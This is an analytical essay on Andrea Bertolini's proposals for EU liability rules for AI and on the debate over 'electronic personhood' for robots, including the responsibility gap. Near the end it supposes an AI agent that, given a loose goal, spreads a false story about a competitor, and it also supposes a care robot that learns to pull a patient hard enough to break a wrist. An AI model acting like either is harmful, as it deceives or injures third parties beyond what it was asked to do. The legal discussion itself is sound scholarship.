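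Contracts could make the clinic's position worse. In 2020, Bertolini wanted the law to favour agreements that divide the risk between companies, provided that those agreements did not affect the victim's claim. The European Parliament was more cautious and asked the Commission to consider rules against clauses that exclude liability, including in contracts between businesses. His proposal would be stronger with such a rule, because a supplier that can refuse all liability in its standard terms has little reason to negotiate.

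Strict liability may also be hard on small firms that develop AI or use it professionally. The Parliament wanted a "strictly proportionate approach" so that these firms could keep innovating, and worried that uncertainty about the risks would make premiums prohibitive. Bertolini responds to concerns about cost in general by arguing that a clear rule makes liability predictable, which helps companies insure against it and pass the premium on to customers.

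Bertolini acknowledges that a firm has to absorb much of the cost if its customers can easily go elsewhere when prices rise. He also points out that a business can insure many users more cheaply than they could insure themselves, but the same economies of scale favour a large company over a start-up. The start-up might have been better off under his 2020 approach, which allowed legislators to cap liability for its class of product. The 2025 proposal has no cap, so a single serious accident could cost a small firm more than its insurance covers.

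## Whether a robot should be a legal person

In all of Bertolini's proposals, a human being or a company pays the victim. In February 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the robot itself might one day pay. In its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, it asked the European Commission to study six ways of dealing with damage by robots. Five concerned insurance and compensation funds. The sixth was to eventually give the most advanced robots a new legal status as "electronic persons", which would make them pay for any damage they caused.

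The Parliament's request on electronic personhood was not binding. The Commission may refuse even a request to propose a law, and here the Parliament asked it only to consider the implications. Members also wrote that for the time being responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". In the same resolution they asked the Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management approach", but Bertolini combines the two.

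### The objections

The sixth option caused such an outcry that few people remember the insurance schemes. In spring 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, organised an open letter to the Commission. It had 156 signatories according to Gizmodo, and 257 by June according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). The signatories called the idea "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Euronews, 2018) and accused the Parliament of overestimating what robots could do.

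The signatories argued that no existing legal model would fit robots. If robots had the status of natural persons (human beings), they would hold human rights such as the right to dignity or citizenship. The company model would not work either, because people represent and direct a company. They also rejected the trust, a common-law arrangement in which one person manages property for another's benefit, because it too would ultimately need a human being.

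The first of these arguments assumes that a legal person must have every right that a human being has. Companies can own property and go to court, but they cannot marry or vote, and a legislator could give robots similarly limited rights. The argument about companies is also hard to reconcile with the signatories' view that it would still be possible to establish who was liable for learning machines. If there are people behind the robot for a victim to sue, those people could presumably represent it as well.

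The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, warned in 2019 that legal personality would weaken the preventive effect of liability law and create a moral hazard in both the development and the use of AI. Bertolini complains that the Committee never explained why, but it is easy to see that a manufacturer has less to gain from making a robot safe if the robot itself must pay for the harm it causes.

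The Commission's Expert Group made the most practical case against legal personhood for robots in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). In the passage that Bertolini quotes, the Group saw "currently no need" for a new kind of legal person, since people or existing companies generally create the risks. An electronic person would need money before anyone could usefully sue it. If victims could claim only that money, liability would in effect be capped, and victims would try to get around the cap by suing the people behind the robot.

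### What a robot is

Bertolini thinks many of the critics were attacking the wrong idea. "Electronic personhood" was a new term with no meaning in any member state's law, and it could be read in two ways. On the ontological reading, a robot is a person because of what it is, for instance because it is intelligent or can learn. On the functional reading, the law calls it a person because that solves a practical problem.

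In 2020 Bertolini declined to say which of these the Parliament had meant. Five years later he wrote that it had meant only the functional one, so the criticism seemed misplaced. The resolution only partly supports this reading. Its proposal comes at the end of a list of insurance schemes, and members described the autonomy of robots as "purely technological". But they also wrote that this autonomy raises the question of robots' "nature" and whether they need a new legal category, so the critics had some reason to be alarmed.

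Bertolini rejects the ontological reading outright. With Francesca Episcopo, a private-law scholar at the University of Pisa, he distinguishes weak autonomy, the ability to choose how to reach a goal, from strong autonomy, the ability to choose the goal. A robot vacuum cleaner that picks its own route has only weak autonomy, because it did not choose the goal of cleaning the floor. In *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?*, Bertolini and Episcopo (2022) argue that current machines are products because they have only weak autonomy and cannot understand that an action is wrong.

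Bertolini also thinks punishing a robot would be pointless, because a robot neither fears punishment nor values its own existence. A court that ordered its destruction would only be taking property from the owner. But companies have no fears either, and fines on them work, when they do, because the people behind the company lose money. The argument about punishment is therefore a good reason not to treat robots as moral beings, but it does not rule out treating them like companies.

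### Someone to pay and someone to blame

People sometimes argue that robots should be legal persons because nobody else is responsible for what a learning machine does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the best-known version of this argument in his 2004 paper *The Responsibility Gap*. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. If the machine keeps learning while in use, they no longer can, and Matthias thought it would be unjust to hold them responsible for the result. He thought society would have to give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not fill.

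Bertolini calls the responsibility gap "at most a misperception". Someone designed the machine and could have designed it differently, for instance to learn under supervision, with new tests before each change, instead of modifying itself in use. Someone else chose to use it, and perhaps a third person altered it or taught it something dangerous. The law can make any of them pay. Bertolini and Episcopo add that if a machine is too unpredictable to be safe, the producer should not have sold it.

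They also point out that employers pay for harm done by their employees, who are far more autonomous than any robot. Kate Darling, a specialist in robot ethics, similarly told Gizmodo that cats make autonomous decisions, but nobody holds them legally responsible.

These replies address who should pay, but Matthias also asked whom we could fairly blame. Suppose a care robot learns that a patient stands up faster when it pulls harder, and one day it breaks the patient's wrist. The manufacturer had tested it as well as anyone could, and the care home had followed the instructions. Strict liability could still make one of them compensate the patient, but neither seems to have done anything wrong. Private law already allows compensation without fault, as when a well-made tyre bursts. A criminal court generally cannot convict anyone without finding fault, so the gap may be real in criminal law.

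Even as a claim about payment, Bertolini's argument describes what the law could do more than what it does. Under existing rules the patient might get nothing, because the care home was not careless and the manufacturer might be able to use the development-risk defence. Bertolini has criticised results like this for years. He accepts that the existing rules may work badly, but he denies that the machine's autonomy leaves legislators with nobody suitable to hold liable.

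### The robot as a company

The functional reading starts from companies, which are legal persons although nobody thinks they have feelings. A company signs contracts in its own name, so its suppliers do not need an agreement with every shareholder. It also owns assets, and if it fails, its creditors can claim those assets but normally not the shareholders' houses.

Bertolini thinks that some class of AI systems might one day need similar treatment. His main reason is the need to coordinate the many software developers, hardware manufacturers and service providers that an expert system may depend on. After an accident, nobody may be able to tell whose work was at fault. If the system were a legal person, these firms could hold shares in it. This would be another way to create a one-stop shop, because the victim would claim from the system, which would pay out of its insurance. The system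 could then recover the cost by giving the firm behind the faulty part a smaller share of the profits.

Separating assets would give the system its own money, made up of its initial capital and whatever it earned. It would also limit the firms' losses, which might persuade them to offer a useful service whose risks they could not otherwise manage. Bertolini mentions as a further reason that governments could tax such entities more lightly to encourage a technology, but he does not pursue it.

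His example of forced disclosure is software for high-frequency trading, which places many orders within fractions of a second. In uncertain markets these programs tend to sell aggressively, and together they can worsen a fall in prices. If each program were a legal person with a duty to register, regulators could see who had a financial interest in it. Bertolini and Episcopo suggest that the register could also set out the tasks the program was allowed to perform. But a register does not require personhood, and in 2017 the Parliament proposed a register for advanced robots as a separate measure.

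For most existing applications, perhaps all, Bertolini prefers other tools to legal personhood. The businesses that make and use AI are mostly companies already. A robot starts with no money, so somebody would have to fund it, quite possibly the producer that would have paid under product liability anyway. If the robot charged for its work, its users would in effect pay a tax to cover accidents. Insurance, a simple cap on damages or a no-fault fund could achieve the same result.

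He nevertheless faults the Expert Group for dismissing personhood for every technology at once, and would instead judge it separately for each class of technology. He adds that liability caps already exist for aircraft and nuclear power, and that an electronic person could follow different rules from a company, as a foundation does. His criticism is a little unfair to the Group, which wrote only that there was "currently" no need for personhood. The Group also said that personality would make sense only if it helped the law deal with new technologies, which is a functional test.

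### An ordinary company or an empty one

Bertolini raises what he calls a valid argument against the functional case, which is that the firms behind an AI system could form an ordinary company. He answers that they may not want to, because a manufacturer of microprocessors has little reason to share profits and liabilities with a software developer. Electronic personhood could make participation compulsory.

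All the benefit here comes from compelling the firms to take part. The law could equally compel them to set up an ordinary company or, more simply, make one of them liable. Compulsory participation would also be awkward to run. A microprocessor manufacturer may supply thousands of products and would have to become part-owner of each one. It is also unclear how many legal persons there would be if 10,000 customers each had a copy of the same program. A single entity for all the copies would look much like a subsidiary of the developer, while 10,000 separate entities might each have almost no money.

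Limiting liability to an electronic person's own assets would be dangerous for victims. If an electronic person had 100,000 euros and caused an accident that cost 2 million, the victims would recover 5 per cent of their losses, and the firms behind it would lose only what they had put in.

Bertolini replies that the law has ways of preventing this. Courts can lift the corporate veil, which means making a company's owners pay despite their legal separation from it, for example in cases of fraud. Legislators could also require insurance, a compensation fund, or a bond large enough to cover the highest liability that could reasonably be expected.

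Lifting the veil is a poor remedy for most victims, who would need to sue the same confusing group of firms that the new entity was supposed to replace. A bond requires an estimate of the possible damage, and Bertolini himself criticized the Expert Group's risk tiers because nobody has the data to estimate the risks of new technology. Insurance has some of the same difficulty, but where it is available it would protect victims well. It would do so equally well if a company held the policy, so personhood would add very little.

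### Later positions

The Parliament dropped the idea in its October 2020 resolution on liability for AI. Members reasoned that legal personality was unnecessary because what AI systems do is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems". This is close to Bertolini's argument against the responsibility gap, but Bertolini and Episcopo thought the conclusion was too broad. They argued that companies are useful even though everything a company does could be described as a set of contracts between people.

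Bertolini and Episcopo disagreed on similar grounds with the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and two colleagues, who had called personhood for robots "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome" in 2017. Bryson's group feared that people would struggle to hold electronic persons to account for violating someone's rights. Bertolini and Episcopo accepted that this might be true in some cases but thought a narrow form of personhood could be justified in others.

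By 2025, Bertolini's position on compensation for accidents had become hard to tell apart from the Expert Group's. He wrote that existing and reasonably foreseeable technologies do not seem to need legal personality for civil liability, because strict liability and insurance would work better. He still saw possible uses for legal personality in capital markets and in intellectual property, where there are disputes over who owns what a machine creates.

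The EU currently treats even the most advanced AI systems as products, as Pizzetti notes in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood*. At a 2018 seminar in Utrecht, the legal scholar Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU had the power to grant robots legal personality, according to RENFORCE Blog.

### Agents with looser instructions

Bertolini's case against the responsibility gap depends on the choices people make when they build and use machines. Those choices explain less of what happens as instructions become looser. A shopkeeper might tell an AI agent to find new customers and let it set its own intermediate goals for several days. By Bertolini's definition, the agent has only weak autonomy, since the shopkeeper chose the overall goal. But the agent might spread a false story about a competitor, which the shopkeeper neither asked for nor expected.

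This changes little about compensation, because strict liability does not depend on what anyone expected. The shopkeeper still chose to use the agent, and a company still built it and probably runs it. Agents like this make carelessness harder to prove, which strengthens Bertolini's case for strict liability but not the case for personhood.

Bertolini's argument is less helpful when the victim cannot find the person who made the choice. Someone could download a model, modify it and run it on rented computers under a false name. A human would still be responsible, but the victim would have nobody to sue. Electronic personhood would not help, since a person in hiding is unlikely to register the agent or give it any money. A compensation fund like the one he suggests for accidents with unidentified drones might help.

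Bertolini cites the law professor Shawn Bayern, who argued in 2015 that some US states might let a limited liability company continue without any members. A founder could set up a company, bind it to follow an algorithm's decisions, and leave. Bertolini sees this as a possible model for giving software a legal status like a company's. It is also a hard case for his reliance on human choices, because the founder's decision might be many years old by the time of an accident, and the victim might be able to recover only whatever money the company had left.

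Bertolini regards machines as products, but he allows an exception for a machine with strong autonomy. In 2020 he wrote that no such machine existed and that the law should ban it if it ever became possible. His reasoning suggests that anyone who built one anyway should pay for the damage, because they chose to build it.
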